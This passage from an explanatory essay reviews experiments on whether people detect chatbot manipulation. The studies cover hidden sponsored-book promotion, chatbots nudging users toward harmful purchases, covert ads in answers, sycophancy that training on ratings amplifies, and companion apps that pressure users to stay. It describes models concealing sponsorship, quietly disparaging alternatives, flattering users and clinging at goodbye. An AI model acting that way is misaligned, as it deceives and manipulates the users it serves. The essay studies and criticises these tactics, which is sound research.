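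The most important objection is that much of this may not be manipulation. If a chatbot tells someone relevant facts they did not know and they change their mind, they have learned something. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among participants who already knew more about an issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less), as one would expect if the AI persuaded people partly by teaching them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could leave citizens better informed, provided its claims are accurate and people can absorb them.

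Their data can't show why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Both would be compatible with good reasoning. But people may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. That would be closer to bypassing their reasoning, even if every claim were true.

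The answer is different under Klenk's theory, where manipulation depends on how the persuader chose its method. The system that scored a dozen replies and sent the one most likely to change the listener's mind took no account of whether that reply gave them a good reason. Klenk could call that manipulative even when the reply was accurate.

These possibilities are hard to tell apart during the conversation. The unrestricted AI made nearly six checkable claims in each reply. A listener would have had to stop and look things up to learn whether the claims were true and what the AI had left out, with the next reply less than a second away.

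## Do people notice when a chatbot has a hidden aim?

Most of the political experiments measured how much a chatbot changed people's views, and few tested whether people noticed that it was trying to influence them. Three other experiments are closer to Nadia's case. In each, participants asked a chatbot for help while it pursued a hidden aim, and the researchers looked for signs that participants had noticed.

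### Five ways to sell an e-book

The largest study is an e-book experiment that Salvi and colleagues ran with 2,012 Americans in January and February 2026. Participants chose from a catalogue of 5,495 popular recent titles and expected to receive the one they picked. Software chose a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

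About 400 people used each of five versions of the shop. The detection score measures how accurately people named the favoured books, and is zero for anyone who reported no bias.

| Version | How it promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | Showed them first, with ordinary catalogue descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
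| Persuasive chat | Wrote its own descriptions to steer people towards them, and kept the sponsorship secret | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Labelled chat | Steered people in the same way, but with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed chat | Steered people subtly, to avoid raising suspicion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. People using the search page picked one at about that rate, within the margin of error. People using the neutral chatbot did so slightly more often than chance, but not reliably more often than people using the search page. Switching from a search page to a chatbot therefore made little difference by itself, while telling the chatbot to persuade had a large effect.

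The share was 5.7 points lower with the label and the warning, but the difference could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a 15-point drop to a 4-point rise, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled and concealed versions as a second study about three weeks after the others, which makes comparisons between the two sets a little less reliable.

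Each chatbot user got one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or one of two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. In the persuasive version, the share of users who chose a sponsored book ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5. But only about 80 people used each model in each version, and no difference between models remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. In the hidden instructions, the researchers told the models that participants had consented to deception. A model might be less likely to mislead customers in a real shop, where nobody has agreed to be deceived.

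### Who noticed the push

The next table splits the detection score into its two parts.

| Version | Reported bias | Correct, among books they named |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7% | 24.4% |
| Neutral chat | 10.7% | 37.6% |
| Persuasive chat | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Labelled chat | 39.9% | 87.3% |
| Concealed chat | 14.6% | 68.0% |

Of every 100 people who used the persuasive version, about 61 chose a sponsored book, compared with 20 expected by chance, and 78 reported no bias.

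About 11% of people reported bias when they used the search page or the neutral chatbot, neither of which argued for a product. Against that rough baseline, active persuasion doubled the reports to 22%. The concealed chatbot's rate was 14.6%, which could differ from the baseline by chance. Still, about two-thirds of the bias reports there were correct, so some people had clearly noticed something.

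These false-alarm rates are imperfect because both systems still put sponsored books first, and a person who said yes may have noticed that. The neutral chatbot's users named sponsored books somewhat more accurately than search users did, but only 43 of the chatbot's users reported bias, too few to support a firm conclusion.

The experiment also lacked a chatbot that wrote its own recommendations without trying to promote anything. Such a chatbot might still describe one book enthusiastically and another only briefly, and some users would presumably call that bias. It is therefore hard to say how many of the reports in the persuasive version were due to the sponsor's influence and how many to the way chatbots ordinarily write.

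The wording of the question matters too. Participants could answer only yes or no to "Did you notice any bias" in the recommendations. Everyone in the labelled version had read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books and had then seen those books marked "Sponsored", but 60% said they had noticed no bias.

It is unlikely that they all missed the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed a book was sponsored but didn't connect this to the way the chatbot argued for it. Or people may not have thought of an openly advertised book as bias. If so, some users of the persuasive version may also have noticed a hard sell and still answered no. The 22.3% figure therefore probably underestimates how many people noticed the chatbot's enthusiasm, though it may be about right for how many thought the advice was unfair.

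Noticing the chatbot's aim also didn't always lead people to resist it. More than half the people in the labelled version took a sponsored book after being told what the chatbot was doing. Some may have decided that a sponsored book could still be a good one, which was true in this shop.

### What the chatbots did

Salvi and colleagues identified eleven tactics in a sample of the conversations. They then used three language models to check every book description for these tactics, and counted a tactic only when all three models detected it.

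The praise for sponsored books was easy to see. Their descriptions were 96 percentage points more likely than those of other books to use superlatives or emotional language, 65 points more likely to tie the book to the reader's stated tastes, and 33 points more likely to present its popularity as a reason to read it. Claims that the catalogue showed to be false were rare, and only 3 points more common for sponsored books.

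The treatment of the other books was less conspicuous. The chatbots more often gave them caveats or warnings, by 55 points, and flat, minimal descriptions, by 42 points. Sponsored books got 67 more words on average. If a reader asked for a fast-paced thriller, the chatbot might describe the sponsored book as exactly the breathless read they wanted, another as clever but slow to start, and a third as "a crime novel set in Oslo".

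Criticizing the alternatives seems to have mattered more than praising the sponsored book. People were about 21 points more likely to choose the sponsored book when the chatbot gave caveats only about the other books than when it spread caveats evenly. The difference was 19 points when it described the other books flatly and 12 points when it tied the sponsored book to the reader's tastes. Superlatives showed no clear association with people's choices, but nearly every description of the sponsored book contained them, so there were few descriptions without them for comparison.

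These are correlations, because the chatbots chose their tactics during the conversation. A reader who asked sceptical questions about one book may have drawn out more caveats and also been less likely to choose it. But the pattern is a plausible reason why so few people reported bias. Shoppers know to discount praise, whereas a remark that a rival book "isn't for everyone" sounds candid, and a dull description makes the book itself seem dull. To recognise either as part of a sales pitch, a reader has to compare all five descriptions and ask why one got so much more effort.

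The researchers also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere. In a real shop, a customer could open another tab and see that the book in Oslo had excellent reviews.

### What concealment cost

Salvi and colleagues describe the concealed chatbot as "nearly invisible". Its detection score was 9.5%, about half that of the persuasive chatbot, which was openly enthusiastic, but it also sold much less. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the persuasive one raised sponsored choices by about 34 points and the detection score by about 14. The concealed one raised them by about 14 and 6 points, roughly two-fifths as much in each case.

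The chatbots seem to have become harder to detect largely because they pushed the sponsored books less. When told to avoid suspicion, they made fewer personal appeals. They also almost stopped giving other books perfunctory descriptions, partly because their instructions asked for descriptions of similar length. Differences in tactics and wording statistically account for over 90% of the drop in how often people chose sponsored books.

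A company might still prefer the subtler version, whose users made sponsored choices twice as often as chance would predict and reported bias about as often as people who had used a plain search page. But this experiment doesn't show that a chatbot can hide its aim without losing any influence. It remains unknown whether a more capable model could.

### Would people stand by their choices?

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them what the experiment was about and which books had been sponsored, and let them decide again. The table shows the share who kept the book.

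| Version | Before the explanation | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chat | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasive chat | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled chat | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Concealed chat | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Before the explanation, the differences between versions were small enough to be due to chance. People were about equally confident that the book suited them whichever version they had used, and they rated their experience with the persuasive and neutral chatbots almost the same (4.16 out of 5 for both). Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots really convinced people, since those who had only given in to pressure should have been quick to take the dollar.

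That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The sponsored books came from the same lists of favourites as the others, so a person steered towards one still got a decent book and had little reason to reject it. Most people in every version preferred a dollar to a book, even though the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. The result shows that the persuasion caused no obvious dissatisfaction, but not what would happen if the sponsor were selling something bad, such as a loan at ruinous interest.

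The drop of about 5 points in the three persuasion versions is larger than it sounds, because only about 38% of people had kept their book in the first place. In the persuasive version, 152 people kept their book at first. After the explanation, 26 of them switched to the dollar, and 5 people who had taken the dollar switched to their book. Some of the 152 had chosen a book that wasn't sponsored, so they had no reason to feel tricked. If 61% of the 152 had a sponsored book, as in the group as a whole, and all 26 who switched to the dollar were among them, then more than a quarter of those who first kept a sponsored book changed their minds.

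Even this may not show that they valued the book less, because taking the dollar was also a way to protest. Learning about the sponsorship lowered the share by about 3 points among users of the neutral chatbot, which hadn't argued for anything, but by only about 1 point among search users. People may object more to paid placement from an assistant they have been talking to than from a list of results. But the drop could also understate how many people felt misled, since someone who has just made a choice may stick to it a few minutes later to be consistent.

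### When the advice is bad for the user

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that tried to steer people towards harmful options, whereas nobody in the e-book shop lost much by following the chatbot. The 233 participants, who took part in English or Chinese, each faced three imaginary situations, either about purchases or about emotional difficulties.

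Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For someone who wanted a fitness tracker, the good option met their needs and budget. One harmful option was suspiciously cheap, had few or no reviews, and was available only by advance order. Another had features the person didn't need and cost more than their budget. The third had a low price but required a subscription that would cost more over time. For someone who had quarrelled with a close friend, the good option was to deal with the problem constructively, while the harmful ones were to avoid it, vent, or take all the blame.

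Participants rated the options, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns and rated the options again. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o and had the participant's scores on a personality questionnaire. The neutral chatbot had instructions to help. The manipulative one earned 100 imaginary points for steering the user towards a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third chatbot had the same hidden aim and a list of eleven manipulation tactics, including flattery, guilt trips and false urgency.

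| Outcome | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Purchases: found the chatbot helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Purchases: mentioned being influenced | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
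| Emotional: moved to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Emotional: found the chatbot helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
| Emotional: mentioned being influenced | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

The figures for moving are based on decisions (three per person), while those for helpfulness and influence are based on people. Moves to a harmful option include switches from one harmful option to another. The table uses the paper's detailed results, which differ slightly from the purchase figures in its abstract (35.8% for the neutral chatbot and 62.3% for the manipulative one).

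People moved to harmful options far more often after talking to a manipulative chatbot, yet most of them called it helpful. Their ratings of how sound, informative and personal the advice was didn't differ reliably from those of people who had used a neutral chatbot. Customer satisfaction scores are therefore a poor way to check whether an assistant is working against its users.

Sabour and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation, but they never asked participants about it directly. The figures for noticing come from an open question about overall impressions. The researchers looked through the answers for remarks such as that the chatbot seemed to have an ulterior motive. Some people may have been suspicious and not thought to mention it. Those who called the chatbot helpful may also have been suspicious, since even a pushy salesperson can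 explain how a fitness tracker works.

The open question does have one advantage over the one in the e-book experiment, because it didn't suggest to anyone that the chatbot might be biased. The answers about the neutral chatbot also provide a real false-alarm rate. None of the 40 people who discussed purchases with it mentioned being influenced, and only one of the 39 who discussed emotional difficulties did. The 11 of 38 people who mentioned being influenced by the chatbot with a list of tactics were therefore almost certainly responding to something it did.

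The situations were imaginary, so participants had nothing to lose by going along with the chatbot. People might question advice more carefully when spending their own money on a weight-loss drug, one of the products in the study. In a real decision, they might also draw on their doubts, past experience and advice from friends.

The researchers also looked for traits that made people easier to steer. When making purchases, people with lower self-esteem were somewhat more likely to switch to a harmful option. But the researchers tested more than 20 characteristics in each area with only about 115 people, so a few such links would appear by chance, and the study can't reliably show who is most at risk.

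### Advertisements inside ordinary answers

A sponsor can also influence someone who isn't choosing a product. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that inserted advertisements into answers to everyday requests. The software assigned each user message to one of 576 topics and picked a product at random from that topic's list of ten. The language model then worked the product into its reply. The software also inferred the user's age, interests and personality from the conversation so that the model could tailor the pitch.

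The researchers had 179 people use a chatbot with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled advertisements. Participants didn't know the study was about advertising. Two of the researchers, Tang and Shin (2026), describe an example in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*. When people asked for a diet and exercise plan, the chatbot suggested a particular calorie-counting app as if it were a neutral recommendation.

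Of the people who used the version with disclosure, 49.15% said they had noticed no advertisements. This may be partly because of the disclosure itself, which appeared in the bottom right-hand corner of the screen and which very few people clicked. But Tang and colleagues also found that people generally noticed the products and didn't think of them as advertisements. The mistake is understandable, because a diet plan that names an app looks like thorough advice, and a chatbot with no sponsor might name one too.

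Participants found answers with unlabelled advertisements more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements, perhaps because naming a product made the advice feel more specific. When the advertisements were disclosed, participants trusted the chatbot less and found it more intrusive. Once they learned about the advertisements, they called the practice manipulative and deceptive, so their earlier approval depended on not knowing the advertisements were there.

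Tang and Shin report that many participants also said the chatbot had affected their decisions, and some said they had "outsourced" their decisions to it. So people can recognise that an assistant has influenced them without realising that someone paid for that influence. Nadia could truthfully say that the assistant had talked her into recommending the lending app, and still think its advice was good.

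Several participants who became curious about the advertising asked the chatbot about it instead of opening the disclosure. Whether asking works depends on what the company allows the chatbot to say. In the e-book experiment, the persuasive chatbot had instructions never to reveal that any books were sponsored, so its answer might have reassured a suspicious customer who asked.

### Crude manipulation is easier to spot

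People sometimes notice a chatbot's hidden aim, and they seem to notice more when the push is cruder. For example, the chatbot that Smith and colleagues first piloted was too obvious for their purposes. In the e-book experiment, people reported bias more often when the chatbot promoted books openly (22.3%) than when it tried to avoid suspicion (14.6%).

The results for purchases in the study by Sabour and colleagues point the same way. Eleven of the 38 people who talked to the chatbot with a list of tactics mentioned its influence, compared with 5 of the 38 who talked to the chatbot with only a hidden aim. The difference could be chance. If it is real, the tactics made the chatbot's influence easier to notice but no more effective, since both chatbots moved people to harmful options about equally often.

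A company would then have no reason to supply a list of tricks, since it could state the goal and let the model choose its own methods. The e-book experiment made a different comparison. Both of its chatbots chose their own methods, but one was told to hold back, and the more noticeable chatbot was also the more effective one. The two experiments suggest that sales talk works better when it is overt, while textbook manipulation tactics may be easier to notice without being more effective.

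The topic of conversation also seems to matter. In the emotional situations, people rarely mentioned influence whichever chatbot they had used, and the differences between the chatbots could easily be due to chance. People who are shopping may expect a sales pitch, and may be less on guard when they ask how to make up with a friend. Salvi and colleagues expect people to get better at detecting commercial persuasion as they get used to it, but nobody has yet followed the same users for long enough to find out.

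### Advertising in real assistants

Companies already use AI assistants to sell advertising. Microsoft began running ads in Bing Chat, now called Copilot, in 2023. By May 2026, according to Tang and Shin, Google and OpenAI had experimented with ads in their chatbots, and OpenAI was rolling them out in ChatGPT. Meta was using people's conversations with its AI tools to choose which ads to show them on Facebook and Instagram. These arrangements change quickly, so some details may be out of date.

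None of this shows that a company has told its assistant to argue for a sponsor, as the researchers did in these experiments. OpenAI said that it would not let advertising alter ChatGPT's answers. An advertisement separate from the answer is closer to the neutral chatbot in the e-book experiment, which put sponsored books first and described them in ordinary language. With that chatbot, people chose sponsored books only modestly more often than they would have by chance. The larger effects, and most of the worry about undetected influence, apply to assistants whose advice serves the advertiser.

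Companies have a commercial incentive to cross that line. Large language models are expensive to run, and the persuasive chatbot sold more than twice as many sponsored books as the neutral one without making customers less satisfied. Users would struggle to tell if a company crossed it, because a single recommendation for a sponsored product could also be honest advice. Outside researchers could compare thousands of answers, but Salvi and colleagues point out that such a system is difficult to audit properly without access to its instructions and records.

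Tang and Shin advise users to look for words such as "sponsored", to be wary of unfamiliar brands and to watch for sudden changes in tone. Being wary of unfamiliar brands would not have helped in the e-book shop, where every title was popular. Paying attention to tone might have helped, since the persuasive chatbot wrote much more, and much more warmly, about one book in five. But the difference in length shrank from 67 words to 29 when the chatbot was told to avoid suspicion.

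## Do people recognise flattery and emotional pressure from a chatbot?

In the advertising experiments, researchers told the chatbots what to promote. Chatbots can also influence people without such instructions, because of how companies train them or because companies design them to keep users talking. Suppose Nadia tells an assistant that she ignored her brother's message because he only writes when he wants money, and asks whether that was fair. If it replies that she was protecting her boundaries, no sponsor gains anything, but she may feel more certain that she was right and be less willing to apologise.

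That reply may be an example of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than is warranted. But if her brother does write only for money, the assistant may be right to take her side. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance.

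### How training can reward agreement

Developers commonly train assistants on people's judgments of their replies, in roughly these steps:

1. A model writes two replies to the same message. One tells Nadia she was right to ignore her brother, and the other asks whether he might have been in trouble.
2. A person picks the better reply.
3. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which replies people will prefer.
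4. The developers adjust the assistant so that its replies score more highly with the reward model.

Sycophancy can enter at the second step. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that raters who have to say which reply is "better" must combine many considerations into one choice, and that they easily mistake agreement with the user for quality. The reward model then learns to reward agreement. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), the fourth step can magnify the bias. If raters chose the more agreeable of two equally good replies 55% of the time, the reward model would give agreement a small bonus, but an assistant trained hard to maximise its score might give the more agreeable reply almost every time.

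In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too sycophantic. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) recounts OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations also suggests that such ratings can reward behaviour users later regret.

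The bias in raters' choices may be smaller than this account implies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, examined three datasets of human preferences. Raters chose the more agreeable of two replies more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right. But on moral and interpersonal questions where the user was wrong, it reached 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies. On the same kind of question in Community Alignment, which samples people in five countries to study diverse values, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply.

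The difference between these collections suggests that it matters a great deal who does the rating and what they think their job is. This casts doubt on the claim in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that no amount of preference data can solve the problem.

Assistants can also learn to agree too readily when a language model grades their answers instead of a person, because instructions to reward empathy or supportiveness can lead the grader to reward validation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with such instructions, choosing values likely to cause trouble, and inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than with instructions that played those values down. Putting a profile of the user directly before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. An assistant that remembers Nadia may therefore be more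 likely to side with her when it shouldn't.

### What flattery does to people in a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, since their charts show differences from the human rate. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so about 48 points more often.

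The models also endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and endorsed 47% of actions in statements describing harmful acts such as forging a signature. These rates exclude replies that took no clear position. For general advice, the typical model gave a clear verdict in only about 885 of 3,027 cases, so the results don't mean that assistants approve of nearly everything people ask about.

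The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table compares people who got affirming replies with those who got critical ones. Differences given in points use a seven-point scale.

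| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher (2.04 points) | 28% lower (1.45 points) |
| Imagined dispute, "human" or "AI" adviser | 801 | 43% higher (1.53 points) | 21% lower (1.03 points) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher (1.04 points) | 10% lower (0.49 points) |

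Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. After critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after affirming ones.

The experiments had no neutral group, partly because readers tended to take "neutral" replies as approval, so they measure the difference between the effects of approval and criticism. Some of that difference may come from critical replies making people more apologetic than they would have been on their own. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some of the criticism may also have been unfair. But the experiments show that the replies affected how people saw their own quarrels. People also preferred the affirming version. They rated its quality 9 to 15% higher, trusted it 6 to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to return to it.

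### Why agreement can look objective

People sometimes consult a chatbot because they expect it to be impartial. The Star's *Seeking a sounding board* (2026) quotes a user who said in 2023 that "the bot is giving me responses based on analysis and data, not human emotions." Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called affirming chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the chatbots had only echoed their views. The affirming replies had more influence on participants who thought the adviser was objective.

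Being told that advice came from an AI did not detectably protect people from its influence. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though an AI wrote every reply. Participants who were told it was an AI trusted it less and rated its advice as lower in quality. But the label did not significantly change how far the reply shifted participants' sense of being right or their willingness to make amends.

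Rathje and others asked about bias more directly in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Participants saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased. Agreeable chatbots made their views more extreme and more certain, while disagreeing ones did the opposite. A chatbot that always disagrees may well be biased, so the participants' mistake was seeing the agreeable ones as unbiased. People who used a writing assistant were likewise better at noticing its bias when they disagreed with it.

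The same experiments suggest that the validation in sycophantic replies made the conversations enjoyable, while the one-sided selection of facts made people's views more extreme. An assistant could therefore drop the validation and still have much the same effect on what people believe.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how sycophancy could mislead even a careful reasoner. A sycophantic assistant chooses examples that would be likely if the user's belief were true, rather than examples that reflect the world as it is. A user who takes them as representative grows more certain with each one without getting closer to the truth. If Nadia suspects that her brother is careless with money, an assistant could remind her of five real occasions when he was and leave out the years he paid his rent on time.

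The paper also tested this with a puzzle in which people tried to discover a rule about numbers. Of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% found it. That was nearly five times the share among those who got their examples from an ordinary GPT model.

### Who spots the flattery?

Bo and colleagues gave 24 students who were new to machine learning two chatbots to help them fix faulty machine-learning models. One chatbot endorsed their misconceptions and the other corrected them, but both were designed to be otherwise alike. Participants did significantly worse at the task and corrected fewer of their misconceptions when using the endorsing chatbot. Yet 71% said they had noticed no difference, and on average participants rated the two equally helpful and reliable. The sample is small, and novices are the least able to notice when a chatbot agrees with an error.

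People recognise flattery much better when they read someone else's conversation. In two studies reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 586 people each read a chat between a user and either a flattering or a challenging chatbot. On a five-point scale of sycophancy, they rated the flattering chatbots 4.09 and 3.94 on average, and the challenging ones 2.70 and 2.92. These differences are very large by the standards of psychology. But the researchers asked readers specifically about flattery and eagerness to please, which a user in the middle of a quarrel has no particular reason to think about.

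The readers' ratings also suggest that fawning is easier to recognise than uncritical agreement. Readers trusted a chatbot less if it seemed to fawn and more if it seemed enthusiastic, but uncritical agreement was unrelated to trust. Nadia might become suspicious of an assistant that calls her message the wisest she has ever written, but she might not suspect one that quietly accepts her account of the quarrel.

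Some users notice when a chatbot flatters them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed ChatGPT's superlatives, compared its answers with other sources or posed as somebody else to see whether its verdict changed. Nadia could try the last method by describing the quarrel as her brother would. But these people were already suspicious, so their methods are little evidence of how often ordinary users notice flattery.

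Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, show how much an ordinary assistant can flatter people before they notice or mind. They compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini in its default form with versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. In automated tests, the default version gave the answer that matched the user's stated opinion 72 to 80% of the time, while a neutral model would do so 50% of the time. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the objective version's final answer was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

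Two hundred people then discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. They rated the objective version lowest for respect and satisfaction, and trusted it less than the default (3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26). They didn't rate the two sycophantic versions, which added more flattery, significantly higher or lower than the default. The study tested only one 2026 model, so it can't show whether assistants have become more or less sycophantic during the year. Cheng and colleagues tested earlier models with different measures, so comparing the two sets of figures wouldn't show a trend either.

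### Companions that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer characters that act as friends or romantic partners, and many earn more when users stay longer. In the working paper *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined what these characters do when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a character and then say it was leaving. They did this 200 times in each of six apps.

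Five of the apps together answered with emotional manipulation in 374 of 1,000 cases (37.4%). The rate was 13.5% for Chai, 26.5% for Character.ai, 31% for Replika, 57% for Talkie and 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never did this.

The researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave either a neutral farewell or one of five replies based on those in the apps. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. Another 1,137 people read a short exchange containing one of the replies and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

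| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Objected in the chat | Would stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | Not measured | 46 |
| Fear of missing out: it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 4% | 43 |
| Restraint: it grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 33% | 74 |
| Pressure to respond: it demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 11% | 60 |
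| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 6% | 48 |
| Emotional neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 21% | 70 |

The objection figures come from samples of about 50 people per reply, all of whom sent at least one more message, so the figures exclude anyone who left in disgust.

All five replies kept people longer than the neutral farewell did, but enjoyment did not explain the effect. People who were told that the companion had one more thing to say stayed out of curiosity. Anger helped explain why people answered the other replies, often briefly. Guilt had no measurable role, perhaps because people feel little obligation to a companion after 15 minutes. In a further experiment, the promise of one more thing worked equally well after a five-minute chat.

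An extra minute and a half is a small effect, and it's natural to ask "what is it?" when someone says they have something to add. The researchers also made participants say goodbye at a set time, when some may not have wanted to leave. A lonely user who gets such replies every evening might respond quite differently, and the experiment can't show how.

### Pressure that is felt, and flattery that isn't

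People who read the exchanges rated all five replies as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. Replies that used restraint or emotional neglect provoked the strongest backlash, including a greater wish to warn others about the app. The promise of one more thing kept people chatting longest and provoked no measurable backlash. The ratings suggest that readers recognised this tactic as manipulative and apparently didn't mind it much, although De Freitas and colleagues conclude that such subtle tactics may escape detection.

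People who recognised the pressure also didn't always leave the conversation. Among those who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and more than 40% were polite about it. One person whose companion had grabbed their arm offered to come back after eight o'clock. People could see what the companion was doing and still partly gave in. Some philosophers' definitions of manipulation exclude this kind of open pressure.

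Flattery seems harder to recognise than emotional pressure. When someone says they want to leave and a companion chatbot begs them to stay, they can feel the conflict. But when an assistant tells Nadia she was right to ignore her brother, it doesn't go against anything she wants at that moment. Her brother has the most reason to object, and he isn't there. Cheng and colleagues found that affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

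### Is it manipulation if nobody planned it?

One could argue that sycophancy isn't manipulation because it isn't aimed at a particular outcome. The lending company wants Nadia to recommend its app, whereas a sycophantic assistant would have praised her just as warmly for answering her brother. On this view, the assistant is a poor adviser, like a friend who hates arguments, and calling it manipulative makes the word less useful for cases where someone really is steering the user.

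Klenk's theory, by contrast, counts indifference to giving people reasons as manipulation, and training on approval looks like a good example of that indifference. Such training favours "you were protecting your boundaries" if people like the sentence, whether or not it is true of Nadia. No one has to intend this result, but that does not settle the dispute over intent.

Companies also share responsibility for flattery because they decide which ratings to train on. Once they know that those ratings favour flattery, it becomes harder to call the effect an accident. Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026) argues that nothing about the technology makes chatbots sycophantic and that companies make them so for profit. That goes too far, since OpenAI withdrew its flattering update and a bias in raters' choices can affect a model without anyone wanting it to.

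De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether developers asked for the companions' clinging behaviour or whether training produced it. Some of the apps let users create the characters, so users may have written some of them to be possessive. Flourish shows that a companion can let people leave without pressuring them to stay, though it is only one app and has a different purpose.

The best argument for leniency is that warmth and validation can help people. In earlier research, De Freitas and others found that AI companions reduced loneliness, largely by making people feel heard. Someone who blames herself for a relative's debts may need to hear that she is allowed to refuse. Rehani and colleagues found that readers who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to rate it as more empathetic, so removing everything that resembles flattery might also remove some comfort.

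An assistant can comfort someone without telling them they are right, however. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, endorsement made people feel more right and less willing to make amends, but changing the tone of the replies to a warm, human-like style made no significant difference to either. An assistant could tell Nadia that her brother's requests sound exhausting and still ask why he wrote this time.

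Building such an assistant may be hard, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim and others in which training models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic. Users may not welcome it either. Naveed and Fain told their objective version to stay respectful, but people still found it less respectful than the others. They can't say whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the chatbot expressed it. Cheng and colleagues found weak evidence that tone matters. When both flattering and non-flattering replies were warm, the flattering ones had a smaller advantage in moral trust, meaning belief in the adviser's integrity. This result was only just statistically significant, and a warmer tone did not significantly narrow the gap in people's ratings of quality or their wish to come back.

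## Why do people miss influence on themselves?

If a friend asked Nadia why she refused her brother the loan, she would probably say that he still owes her money from the first one. She would mean it, and might not think of the assistant at all. Psychologists studied explanations like hers decades before chatbots existed, and their findings suggest several reasons why so few people in the chatbot experiments said that anything had steered them.

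### Plausible reasons instead of observed ones

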